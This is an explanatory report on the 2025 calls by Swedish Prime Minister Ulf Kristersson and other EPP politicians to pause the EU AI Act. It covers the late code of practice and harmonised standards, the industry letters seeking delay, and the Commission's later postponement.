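# Calls by EPP politicians in 2025 to pause the EU AI Act

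## The AI Act's timetable, the late guidance and the EPP

In 2025 several politicians from the European People's Party (EPP), the main centre-right party family in the European Union, asked for parts of the EU's AI Act to start later than planned. Ulf Kristersson, the prime minister of Sweden, made the best-known of these calls in June. The European Commission, the EU's executive, rejected the idea in July, then proposed its own delay in November, which became law in 2026. The dispute was largely about timing, because companies faced fixed dates for complying with the Act while the documents that would explain how to comply were running late.

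The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, governs the sale and use of AI in all EU countries. It bans a handful of practices, such as social scoring, and places strict duties on "high-risk" AI systems. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, gives examples of high-risk systems that include software that sorts job applicants' CVs, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many different tasks and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Commission wrote its draft law in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Parliament and the national governments added the rules for such models later, during the negotiations.

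The AI Act imposes different sets of duties with different start dates, though in 2025 people often spoke of it as a single set of rules with a single deadline. For example, if a company sells CV-sorting software built on another firm's language model, the model's developer has duties under the general-purpose AI (GPAI) chapter and the software company has duties under the high-risk chapter. Companies were waiting for a different kind of guidance on each set of duties.

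### The original calendar

Parliament and the Council (where ministers from the national governments vote on EU laws) signed the Act on 13 June 2024, according to European Sources Online. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Some news reports wrongly say this happened in June, probably because the Act's official title carries the date of signing. Hardly anyone had duties under the Act in August, because EU laws often enter into force well before their duties start to apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives four later dates on which duties start to apply.

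| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibitions, definitions and a duty to promote AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of GPAI models; deadline for countries to name their supervisory authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those for high-risk systems in listed areas such as recruitment; enforcement begins |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law |

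Article 113 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, sets a date for each group of rules without conditions, so the rules apply whether or not guidance is ready. DLA Piper's *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act's entry into application* (2025) describes a Polish-led initiative among EU governments in June 2025 that reportedly sought to delay the Act for as long as the technical standards were missing. The firm also pointed out that guidance had been late from the start. The Commission issued its guidelines on prohibited practices on 4 February 2025, two days after the prohibitions took effect.

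### The code of practice, for general-purpose models

The GPAI duties are broad. For instance, every provider must document its model and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but the Act does not specify what that policy requires of a program that collects text from the web. Providers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

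The voluntary code of practice fills in the detail of the Act's duties for GPAI providers. A provider that signs the code can point to it as evidence of compliance. One that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises GPAI models, appointed them and ran the process. According to the Commission, more than 1,400 participants from companies, universities, civil society, rightsholders and governments took part. The experts had to listen to the participants but did not need their agreement.

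The Act required the code of practice to be ready by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties began. The experts had published three drafts by March, but they missed the deadline for the final text. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, notes that none of the three drafts satisfied the interested parties. Rightsholders wanted strict technical measures on the use of their works in training, and model providers wanted more freedom.

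In a message to participants, quoted in LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), the AI Office attributed the extension to longer feedback rounds "as requested by all stakeholders" and to a four-week consultation on a companion set of guidelines. *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* (Kroet, 2025) reports that an AI Office official told Euronews much the same. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers get confirmation of delays to EU code of practice*, gave a more political account, in which the Commission wanted to align the code with those guidelines and get the big AI companies on board at a time of pressure from the US government. Meta had said in February that it would not sign the version current at the time, and the US Mission to the EU had sent a letter criticising the code in April.

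These accounts are compatible. A voluntary code has little effect if the main providers refuse to sign it, so extra rounds of feedback were also a way to win signatures. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive mattered.

By the end of June 2025 the code was about eight weeks late, and the duties it was supposed to explain would apply in less than five weeks. The Commission published it on 10 July, so providers had 23 days with the final text instead of three months. If there had been no code by August, or an inadequate one, the Act would have allowed the Commission to set common rules itself.

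### Harmonised standards, for high-risk systems

Providers of high-risk systems were waiting for harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that turn legal requirements into things an engineer can build and test. Since the 1980s, EU product legislation has set out the essential requirements and left standards bodies to work out the technical detail. For the AI Act, the Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, dataset quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

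Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries, and they have had a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, since 2021. The Commission requests the standards, sends observers to the meetings and reviews the results. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who was looking into the process, it said that standard-setting is a private activity based on consensus and that it has no power to interfere in the technical content. So the Commission could press the committee to hurry but couldn't finish the drafts itself.

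A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity" once the Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. The European Commission describes this benefit as unique to harmonised standards, and the code of practice does not give it. Standards are voluntary, so a company can work from the text of the Act instead, though it then carries more of the legal risk if an authority disagrees with its reading. Legally, a standard is therefore an easier way to show compliance, though people who wanted a delay tended to see a missing standard as a gap in the law. The distinction may not seem important to a small firm without a compliance department.

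The standards were much further behind than the code. The Commission first requested them in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and set a deadline of April 2025, according to slides from JTC 21 in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). News reports at the time usually gave the deadline as August 2025. In April 2025 CEN-CENELEC told Euronews that the work would run into 2026 (Kroet, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, 2025).

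The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reports that when JTC 21 met in Norway in May 2025, its drafts on risk management and quality management had just gone to a committee ballot. The committee expected to vote on its conformity assessment draft by September, and the working group on the central "trustworthiness framework" was still deciding whether to split that document into parts. After a committee ballot, a standard still has to go through a public enquiry, a final vote and then a review by the Commission.

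On 23 June 2025 the European Commission replaced its old standardisation request with a new one. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) acknowledges "significant delays" and sets a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later, although CEN-CENELEC had already said publicly that it would need until 2026. JTC 21's slides from September give the deadline as August 2026, which contradicts the signed decision but fits the state of the drafts far better. The slides also put delivery of the first standards in the second half of 2026, when the high-risk duties would be starting or already in force.

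In its slides, JTC 21 attributed its slow progress to the technical difficulty of the work, the time it takes to reach consensus and the many experts who had joined with no experience of drafting standards. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, adds a reason that I think outsiders would easily miss.

The existing international standards on AI risk mostly protect the organisation that uses the AI, while the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 therefore could not simply adopt them and had to write much of its material from scratch.

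The Joint Research Centre also makes clear that the Commission's request does not cover the GPAI duties. The late standards were therefore no reason to postpone the rules of August 2025, nor was the late code a reason to postpone those of August 2026. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews (2025) in April that, for the high-risk rules, the Commission "might consider temporary alternative solutions" to guide companies if the standards came late.

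### How a start date can change

The dates are part of the Act, so changing them requires a new law. The Commission has to propose it, and Parliament and the Council must then agree on the same text. No prime minister or member of the European Parliament (MEP) can suspend the Act, nor can the Commission acting alone.

The EU can postpone rules quickly. On 26 February 2025 the Commission proposed delaying rules on corporate sustainability reporting by two years and rules on supply-chain checks by one. Parliament approved the text on 3 April and the Council on 14 April, according to *'Stop the Clock' proposal of Omnibus 1* (2025), a notice from DRSC, Germany's accounting standards body. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts 'Stop the clock' directive* (2025) attributes the speed to a compromise to leave the Commission's proposal unchanged. The procedure took 47 days. At that pace, a proposal to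 postpone the GPAI duties would have had to be made by mid-June to be adopted before 2 August 2025. The high-risk rules were still more than a year away.

That directive made "stop the clock" a familiar phrase in Brussels. It means changing the law so that duties begin later, and companies don't have to comply until the new date. In a grace period the duty already exists, but the authorities don't enforce it yet, or not fully. Withdrawing a rule removes it altogether. If the rule is already law, withdrawing it takes an act of Parliament and the Council, as delaying it does. The Commission can withdraw a proposal that they have not yet adopted, and in February 2025 it announced that it would do so with its draft directive on liability for harm caused by AI.

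The AI Act had a grace period for GPAI models from the beginning. The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could fine providers only from August 2026. For that first year, the AI Office promised to assume good faith if a company had signed the code but did not yet follow all of it, and to help it catch up. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 had until August 2027 to comply, which is closer to a later start date than to a grace period. The high-risk rules had no grace period in the original timetable, because the duties and their enforcement began together.

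Politicians did not always keep to these meanings. Some said "grace period" when they wanted a later start date, and "pause" could mean either. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which the European Parliament and Council of the EU adopted, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

### The EPP and its office-holders

The EPP is a federation of national parties, mostly Christian democratic and conservative. Its MEPs sit as the EPP group, the largest in the European Parliament. Politicians from its member parties also lead national governments and serve in the Commission. Here, "the EPP family" means all of these politicians, including the MEPs. Six of them matter most to the calls for a pause.

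| Politician | National party | Post in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ulf Kristersson | Moderates (Sweden) | Prime minister |
| Friedrich Merz | CDU (Germany) | Chancellor from May |
| Ursula von der Leyen | CDU (Germany) | President of the Commission |
| Henna Virkkunen | National Coalition Party (Finland) | Executive Vice-President of the Commission, in charge of digital policy |
| Arba Kokalari | Moderates (Sweden) | MEP |
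| Axel Voss | CDU (Germany) | MEP |

Kristersson and Merz belonged to the European Council, where heads of state and government set the EU's general direction but pass no laws. Kokalari and Voss could amend and vote on a change to the Act, but only after the Commission had proposed one. Anyone in the party who wanted a later start date therefore had to persuade the Commission first. Its responses came from von der Leyen, who belonged to the same national party as Merz and Voss, and Virkkunen, who signed the new request for standards of 23 June.

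Some EPP politicians asked for a pause while others spoke for the Commission, which refused it. Commissioners must act independently of national governments and defend the law until it is changed, whereas Kristersson was free to call publicly for a delay. The differing positions don't mean that EPP politicians had coordinated, or that the party was divided.

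## The case for a pause made by Kristersson and other EPP politicians

Kristersson set out his objection to the AI Act on 23 June 2025, before the EU committee of the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament. The government consults this committee before EU summits, and the European Council was due to meet on 26 and 27 June. The Riksdag's minutes, *Information och samråd inför möte i Europeiska rådet den 26–27 juni 2025* (2025), show that he spent most of his opening statement on Ukraine, the Middle East, defence, crime and migration.

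Kristersson mentioned AI briefly, in a passage about simplifying EU rules. He gave as an example of "confusing" rules that the AI Act was about to take effect without common standards. He saw an obvious risk that Europe would keep falling behind technologically and that companies would not release new products and applications there. He said this would hold back business, innovation and investment, and that he would point this out at the summit.

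He did not ask for a pause, a delay or a grace period, either in that statement or in his later answers to the committee. The word "pause" appears in the minutes only where two opposition members discuss the EU's association agreement with Israel. All eight parties spoke, and nobody else mentioned the AI Act. At the end the chair noted support for the government's position, with the Left Party dissenting on international law and asylum. The committee therefore backed a complaint about missing standards without being asked to back a change of dates.

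It isn't clear which rules Kristersson meant. The duties for GPAI models were next, starting less than six weeks later, but the late standards concerned only the high-risk rules, which were due to apply in August 2026. If he was using "standards" in the technical sense, he was referring to the high-risk rules.

### From a complaint to a request for delay

Kristersson had been criticising EU technology rules for months. On 20 February 2025, at the Techarena conference in Stockholm, he warned that Europe could become "some kind of a museum" if its economy kept growing more slowly than those of the United States and China. According to Newsio's *Europe risks becoming a ‘museum’ if it doesn’t innovate in AI*, he asked for less regulation and better access to capital and talent, and complained that uncertainty about European legislation made it hard for companies to use the latest technology.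 He made a similar complaint to the committee in June, but in the quoted February remarks he mentioned neither standards nor a delay.

On 25 June, two days after the committee hearing, Kristersson's office confirmed that he would raise pausing the Act's implementation at the summit. Politico had already reported that he wanted a pause. Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure*, which carried the confirmation, described him as the first head of government to call for one. However, "pausing" is the reporter's paraphrase, and the article does not specify how long the pause would last or which rules it would cover.

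Later reports were even vaguer. The American radio station KFGO carried a story that discussed the GPAI rules due on 2 August and then immediately reported that Kristersson had asked the EU to pause the Act. His complaint about standards gives no reason to postpone the GPAI rules, but a reader could easily conclude from the story that he wanted them postponed.

Sweden's minister for EU affairs, Jessica Rosencrantz, reported on the Brussels summit to the same committee the following week. In the Riksdag's *Återrapport från möte i Europeiska rådet den 26–27 juni 2025* (2025), she names Ukraine, the Middle East, defence and the EU's role in the world as the subjects that dominated the summit. She mentioned AI only when answering a question about competitiveness. She said Kristersson had raised the AI rules and the need to get common standards in place as the EU introduces more of those rules.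 The request she described was for standards, much like the one he had announced on 23 June. He may have said more, but the leaders meet behind closed doors.

There is little sign that the other leaders took up his point. Drachenberg and Zamponi (2025) summarise the results for the European Parliament's research service in *Outcome of the European Council meeting of 26 June 2025*. They report that the leaders wanted "simplicity by design" in EU law and asked the institutions not to add administrative burdens. Their summary doesn't mention the AI Act.

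Kristersson made his clearest request in a July letter to von der Leyen, which was not reported in the press until MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025) covered it in September. He asked for the Commission's coming package of changes to digital laws to include a grace period for the AI Act, deal with overlapping rules, and reform the telecoms sector. It is unclear from MLex's summary whether he wanted a later start or a period without fines, or which rules the grace period would cover.

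By the autumn, Kristersson was speaking about simplification in general. In *Statement of Government EU Policy*, a speech to the Riksdag on 12 November, Kristersson (2025) said that Sweden had made concrete proposals to simplify the rules on AI and other new technologies. He called the European Parliament's 1,000 amendments to the Commission's simplification plans a sign of obstruction. He did not mention the AI Act or a delay, although the Commission proposed a delay a week later.

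Kristersson is still prime minister. Cole (2026) reports in *Sweden set for new right-wing government as left fumbles grip on power* that his bloc lost its majority in the election of 13 September 2026, winning 173 seats to the other parties' 176. Those parties then failed to agree on a government. The Centre Party changed sides, and the Riksdag approved Kristersson for a second term on 30 November. His new cabinet, presented on 4 December, rests on four parties with 136 of the 349 seats, according to Xinhua's *Swedish PM unveils new gov't, outlines policy agenda* (2026).

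### Other EPP politicians, and supporters from other parties

Arba Kokalari, an MEP from Kristersson's party, made a more precise request in the same week of June. If the standards came late, she wanted the EU to "stop the clock" on some of the Act's rules so that companies would have longer to prepare. Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?* quotes her alongside Kristersson as if they had asked for the same thing, but her proposal depended on the standards being late and would have left the rest of the Act on schedule.

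In 2026 Kokalari was one of the European Parliament's two co-rapporteurs on the Commission's proposal for such a change, so she helped lead the work on the text and negotiate it with the other groups. In the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, she asks for "predictable, stop-the-clock, simplified rules" and for an end to overlaps. By then she wanted to change the content of the rules as well as their dates.

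At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025, Germany and France asked for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules. Their request was more specific than anything Kristersson had said in public, because it named both the rules and the length of the delay.

The request came from the German and French governments, so it would be an exaggeration to call it an EPP demand. Merz governs Germany with the Social Democrats, and French President Emmanuel Macron is a liberal. Germany's interest also predated the request. Stieffatre's *AI Act CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation* lists Germany in late June, along with Poland and the Czech Republic, among the countries where the idea of stopping the clock was gaining ground.

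Ministers had discussed the idea before Kristersson raised it. At a meeting in Luxembourg on 6 June, the Polish state secretary for digital affairs, Dariusz Standerski, promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism for certain parts of the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*. Czechia made its own proposal, according to *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Kristersson brought the subject to the heads of government and the newspapers.

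Several of these early supporters came from outside the EPP. A left-wing party ran Poland's digital ministry, although Prime Minister Donald Tusk's Civic Platform belongs to the EPP. The Civic Democrats, who led the Czech government, sit with a more right-wing group in the European Parliament. Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, who was still pressing for a delay in October, belongs to the Danish Moderates. That party sits with the liberals and has no link to Kristersson's Moderates. Most of these politicians gave the same reason for wanting a delay.

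### The argument from missing standards

Spelled out, the reasoning behind the calls goes roughly like this:

1. In practice, companies need harmonised standards to comply with the high-risk rules.
2. The standards will not be ready when those rules start to apply.
3. If the rules start anyway, companies will face extra costs and hold back products, while the public gets little added safety.
4. The rules should therefore start later.

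The claim that the standards would be late is the easiest to accept, since the standards committee itself did not expect to deliver the first ones before the second half of 2026. The Government of Sweden's *Omnibus VII regelförenklingar på det digitala området*, a memo to the Riksdag on the Commission's later proposal, repeats the Commission's finding that standards for high-risk systems were missing. It adds that most EU countries had not yet named the authorities that would supervise the Act. In many countries, a company with no standard to follow would therefore not have known whom to ask for guidance.

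It is more doubtful that companies need the standards at all, since following them is voluntary. For most of the listed areas, including recruitment and credit scoring, Article 43 makes providers responsible for checking their own systems, with no outside body involved, whether or not a standard exists. A firm selling CV-sorting software could therefore assess its product, document the result, sign a declaration of conformity and go on selling without any harmonised standard.

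Biometric systems are different because a missing standard changes the legal procedure. A company that makes software to identify people at a distance by their faces can assess the system itself if it follows harmonised standards. If there are none, and the Commission has not provided a substitute, the company must pay an independent assessor, known as a notified body. The makers of some products already covered by EU safety law can lose the option of self-assessment in a similar way.

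Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" if the standards bodies miss their deadline, and companies that follow these get the same legal presumption. Late standards therefore gave the EU a reason to act, but postponing the rules was not its only option.

Most companies can therefore comply without standards, but they may be unable to show it with any confidence, which is a better argument for a delay than the claim that they cannot comply. Article 10, for example, requires training data to be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors. Suppose the CV-sorting firm has trained its system on 200,000 past applications, few of them from people over 55. The Act doesn't specify how many would be enough. If there were a standard, the firm could follow a set method and rely on the presumption of conformity. For now, it has to choose a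 method, decide what counts as a good result, write down its reasons and hope that the authority agrees. It may have to redo much of the work when the standard appears.

A large company can give the work of complying with the Act to its lawyers and engineers, but a firm with 15 employees may have to hire consultants or give up the product. Kristersson told the Riksdag committee on 23 June that complicated EU rules cause smaller companies more trouble than large ones. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though for small firms the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

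It is hard to tell from what the politicians said how large the extra cost would be. Kristersson gave the committee no estimate and named no company that had held back a product because a standard was missing. His worry is plausible, but he offered no evidence for it.

Some compliance work also doesn't depend on standards. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise's *EU pauses rules on high-risk AI* (2025) welcomed the Commission's proposal for a delay, because the employers' group holds that rules must be workable before they take effect. But the group's Adam Ack told companies not to treat the delay as a pause button. Ack said those that already map their AI systems and strengthen their internal governance will be best prepared when the clock starts again. If so, companies could have begun this work without waiting for JTC 21's standards.

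Stage Olsen argued most bluntly that an early start would bring costs without safety. In Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*, she says of companies without guidelines and standards, "if they can't comply, what's the point?" Kristersson had made the argument more carefully in June, when he told the committee that rules that become almost impossible to follow help neither companies nor the good intention behind them.

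This goes too far if it means that the public would gain nothing. A firm that tests its CV software for bias with its own method will probably catch some problems, even if another firm uses a better method. The argument supports a weaker claim, that the same money would buy more protection once there was a common method. Kristersson's other worry, about products that never reach Europe, doesn't depend on this point, because a company unsure of its legal position may stay away however useful its own tests are.

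Even if accepted in full, the argument supports delaying only the high-risk rules, and only until the standards are available, rather than pausing the whole AI Act. Kokalari's call fits the argument best because she tied the delay to the standards and limited it to certain parts of the Act. A fixed delay is easier for companies to plan around, but it can turn out too short. The 12 months that Germany and France wanted would have moved the first high-risk rules to August 2027. If JTC 21 had kept to its schedule, companies would by then have had the first standards for between seven and thirteen months, minus the time the Commission needed to review them.

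## How the calls related to the code of practice and the industry letters

The technology industry wanted a broader pause than the delay to the standards could justify. In four appeals between 5 June and 3 July 2025, lobbyists, founders and chief executives asked the EU to postpone the rules for general-purpose AI as well as those for high-risk systems. They complained at least as much about the late code of practice as about the standards.

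| Date in 2025 | Who asked | Rules covered | Length of delay | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group | GPAI rules, and others where standards were late | Not specified | Code and other GPAI guidance missing |
| 26 June | CCIA Europe | The Act in general, above all the GPAI rules | Until the missing documents are ready | Guidance and standards missing |
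| 30 June | About 30 founders and investors | The Act in general | Until the rules are clear | Code unfinished |
| 3 July | Nearly 50 heads of companies and associations | GPAI and high-risk rules | Two years | Guidance missing, and time to simplify the rules |

### CCIA Europe's statements

CCIA Europe is the European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Its members include Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Apple, according to Reuters' *Tech lobby group urges EU leaders to pause AI Act*. It first called for a pause in *Making the Apply AI Strategy work* (2025), its response to a Commission consultation. Andrews dates the response to 5 June in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*.

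Less than two months before the GPAI duties began, the group pointed out that three documents were missing: the code, the Commission's guidelines on the GPAI rules, and a template for the summary of training data that providers must publish. It asked for a postponement that would leave companies a "reasonable compliance window", but did not say how long that should be. It also wanted to postpone other requirements where standards were late, and to give companies time to correct honest mistakes before authorities fined them.

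On 26 June, as the European Council met, CCIA Europe asked the heads of government to have the Act postponed "until all missing elements are in place". This would protect companies from having to comply without guidance, but they couldn't plan around a delay with no end date, and any further delay to the standards would also postpone the law. Companies were helping to draft the standards and the code, so they would have had less reason to finish them quickly.

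### The founders' letter and the chief executives' letter

Johannes Schildt, who founded the Stockholm health company Kry, wrote the founders' letter, *Europe Must Hit Pause on the AI Act*. Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) published it on 30 June, although some accounts date it to 1 July. The signatories included Anton Osika, Fredrik Hjelm and Max Junestrand, who run the Swedish companies Lovable, Voi and Legora, and the British investor and podcaster Harry Stebbings. They wanted a pause until the rules were legally clear. Their main complaint was about the code of practice, and they wrote that "companies cannot comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form".

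Supporters of the pause had quite different reasons. In Sifted's *Startups rally against AI Act ahead of crunch EU meeting* (2025), a representative of the navigation company TomTom, whose founders had signed, pointed to the lack of agreed standards. Oscar Höglund of the music company Epidemic Sound wanted more time because he feared the code would weaken protection for artists. Karl Rosander of Nordic Air Defence, a Stockholm drone maker, thought the whole Act had to be reconsidered. Finishing the code quickly would have satisfied some of these people, but not Rosander, and it would have satisfied Höglund only if the text became stricter.

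The letter of 3 July came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of European companies led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst. The signatories asked von der Leyen, Virkkunen and two other commissioners for a two-year "clock-stop" on the high-risk and GPAI duties. One reason they gave was that guidelines and standards were missing. They also wanted time for "further simplification of the new rules", so publishing the code a week later could not have fully met their request.

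Reports differ on how many people signed. heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* counts 46, while RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* lists 50 organisations. The copy on the initiative's website now has 58 names, including eight organisations missing from that list, so the total probably grew after publication. The signatories include Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, the French language model developer. Siemens Energy also signed, though some reports instead name Siemens, a separate company. Harold Goddijn of TomTom signed both letters.

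Alphabet and Meta did not sign the letter of 3 July, but TechDefused's *EU CEOs want to stall the AI Act* describes the signatories as "more than 45 European companies, including Google owner Alphabet and Meta". The mistake may have come from wire reports that listed everyone who wanted a delay in one sentence. Reuters' *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules may apply* (2025), for instance, mentions Google and Meta, then European companies such as Mistral and ASML, and then several governments. The difference matters because Google and Meta develop large general-purpose models and had a direct interest in the August deadline. Most of the signatories mainly use AI or build products on it, and the high-risk rules of 2026 would usually matter more to a company such as an airline or a bank.

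### Who influenced whom

Kristersson's call influenced the founders' letter, which business leaders signed, many of them Swedish. Schildt told Sifted that the prime minister's stand inspired him, and he drafted the letter within days. The signatories also cited Kristersson's warning that Europe could fall behind technologically, according to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025).

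But he can't have started the industry's campaign, because CCIA Europe had asked for a postponement 18 days before he spoke to the Riksdag committee. On 6 June, Helzer and Torres (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce backed the Polish proposal to stop the clock. The two-year figure was also circulating by then. Andrews reports from the ministers' meeting that the Czech deputy minister Jan Kavalirek had suggested a two-year postponement of all parts of the Act not yet in force.

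On 26 June CCIA Europe wrote that it was "echoing appeals from various national governments" and MEPs, and the signatories of the 3 July letter welcomed "recent discussions" about a postponement. Neither named Kristersson. By then, companies were citing politicians to show that their request was reasonable, and politicians could cite the companies. This can make support look broader than it is, since some of them were repeating each other.

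It is harder to tell whether the industry influenced Kristersson. He made his call after CCIA Europe made its own, which is consistent with lobbyists having persuaded him. But the delays were public, other governments had already raised them, and he had been criticising EU technology rules since February. He also spoke to the committee about standards, whereas CCIA Europe's main complaint was about the GPAI documents. If he had borrowed the group's argument, I would expect him to have mentioned the code.

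### Swedish business groups

Swedish employers' organisations mostly set out their positions months after Kristersson's call, and those positions differed. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise came closest to his complaint about standards. When it welcomed the Commission's proposal in November, it noted that the GPAI rules already applied and did not ask to delay them. In a position paper of January 2026, it called the high-risk start date the most urgent part of the proposal and wanted the EU to settle it separately. It also disliked letting the rules start earlier if standards were ready, because companies would have to plan for more than one possible date.

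Almega, which represents 10,000 companies in the service sector, went further in its *Feedback to the European Commission regarding the Digital Omnibus* (2025), dated 14 October, by asking for at least 24 more months for the high-risk rules and a "grace" period for implementing the GPAI code. It pointed out that the Commission did not expect to publish its high-risk guidelines until February 2026 and that companies need up to two years to adapt to new standards. Both points support postponing the high-risk rules, but Almega gave no separate reason for its request about the code. Kristersson had also asked for a grace period in his July letter.

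In *A sigh of relief for new AI rules?* (2025), published that month by the technology industry group TechSverige, Fredrik Sand welcomes a Swedish government inquiry's proposals for applying the Act and asks Sweden not to add requirements of its own. He also wants the supervisory authority to have enough money for guidance and for a "sandbox", where companies can test AI systems under supervision. He does not mention a pause. Sweden could act on all of these requests itself, while the pause Kristersson requested needed action by the EU.

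### Whether the argument extends to general-purpose models

Kristersson's complaint about missing standards does not directly concern the GPAI rules, but it reflects a more general principle that companies should not have to comply before they have the documents that explain how. If that principle is right, it should also apply when a code of practice is late.

The industry's case rests on the short time left. Providers had only about three weeks with the final code. A copyright policy or a procedure for evaluating a model can take months to set up, and a company that starts early may have to change it once the guidance appears. Surveys also suggested that companies were confused. Reuters cites one by Amazon Web Services in which more than two-thirds of European businesses said they struggled to understand their responsibilities under the Act. However, Amazon is a member of CCIA, and most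 businesses in such a survey would not be GPAI providers.

Caroli and Uuk (2025) reply in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* that the code is voluntary and the duties are already in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act. Companies had known the start date since mid-2024 and could comply without following the code. Only a handful of companies face the strictest duties, and many of those had already published safety frameworks under commitments made at a summit in Seoul. Neither author is neutral. Laura Caroli worked on the Act for one of its lead negotiators in Parliament, and Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that took part in drafting the code.

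I think Caroli and Uuk are right about the law, though "voluntary" makes the choice sound easier than it was. A company that doesn't sign faces "a more complex compliance effort" and perhaps closer scrutiny, according to the law firm Jones Day. A company can also know for a year that it needs a copyright policy and still not know what the AI Office will accept.

The training-data summary supports the industry's argument better than the code does. Article 53 requires providers to write this summary using a template from the AI Office, so the duty depended on the missing document. The Commission published the template on 24 July, nine days before the duty began. Providers could gather the information in advance, but they couldn't know how much detail they would have to give.

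Start-ups had a different problem, because many of the companies behind the founders' letter build products on models that others have trained. Some also adapt those models, and until the Commission published its guidelines on 18 July, they could not be sure how much adaptation would make them GPAI providers themselves. The guidelines set the threshold high, at roughly a third of the computing power used to train the original model, so most start-ups had no GPAI duties to postpone. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, an AI advocacy group, told Reuters that the code shows business customers what quality they can expect from a model, so start-ups may even benefit from it.

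The Act already gave the few companies that did have duties a year without fines and extra time for existing models. The shortage of time in July 2025 justifies leniency of this kind, but once the guidance existed, it was a weak reason for the two further years that the chief executives wanted.

Their other reason, the wish to simplify the rules, doesn't depend on late guidance. One can reasonably want a simpler law, but then the argument should be about which duties to remove. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, kept closer to the argument from standards. Its *Joint Letter* asks only for a delay to enforcement of the high-risk rules.

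Even so, Kristersson was right in principle about a recurring fault in how the EU planned the Act. In May 2026, CCIA Europe (2026) complained that the rules on labelling AI-generated content were due to start on 2 August even though the code and guidelines for them were unfinished. Kai Zenner, who ran Axel Voss' office in Parliament, told Andrews that Voss and others had warned during the original negotiations that the deadlines were too short. But Zenner did not want the EU to back down under pressure. He thought regulators should implement the Act as well as they could, so an EPP politician's office could accept the complaint without supporting a pause.

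### The code's last weeks

In early July the Commission considered delaying the code of practice, which many people mistook for a delay to the law. *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Google and other companies had asked for a grace period to comply with the code. On 3 July Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the AI Board, where national governments discuss how to apply the Act, was considering the end of 2025 for implementing the code, and that this would still be well before enforcement began.

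It wasn't obvious what a later date for the code would mean, because a voluntary code has no legal start date. Caroli and Uuk took it to mean that signatories would get time to put the code into practice, while the AI Act's duties would still begin on 2 August. Regnier ruled out any pause in the law on 4 July but said the later date for the code was still under discussion, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*.

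The Commission treated the high-risk rules as a separate decision. Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that Virkkunen told Politico she would decide by the end of August whether to delay them, depending on whether the standards were ready. However, heise online reported that her decision depended on the code, which would have made a document about GPAI models the test for postponing unrelated rules.

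Companies and their critics argued over who had shaped the final text. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* accuses the Commission of giving a few American companies privileged access in the last weeks. Caroli and Uuk confirm that some workshops were only for model providers, but consider this understandable because the providers would have to carry out the measures. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, some MEPs complained that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft while Parliament had no say on it.

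The extra influence didn't satisfy the industry's lobbyists. When the Commission published the code on 10 July, CCIA Europe said it still placed a "disproportionate burden" on providers. The group's Boniface de Champris told IAPP that the safety measures had become simpler but the provisions on copyright complaints had got worse. He again asked for more time.

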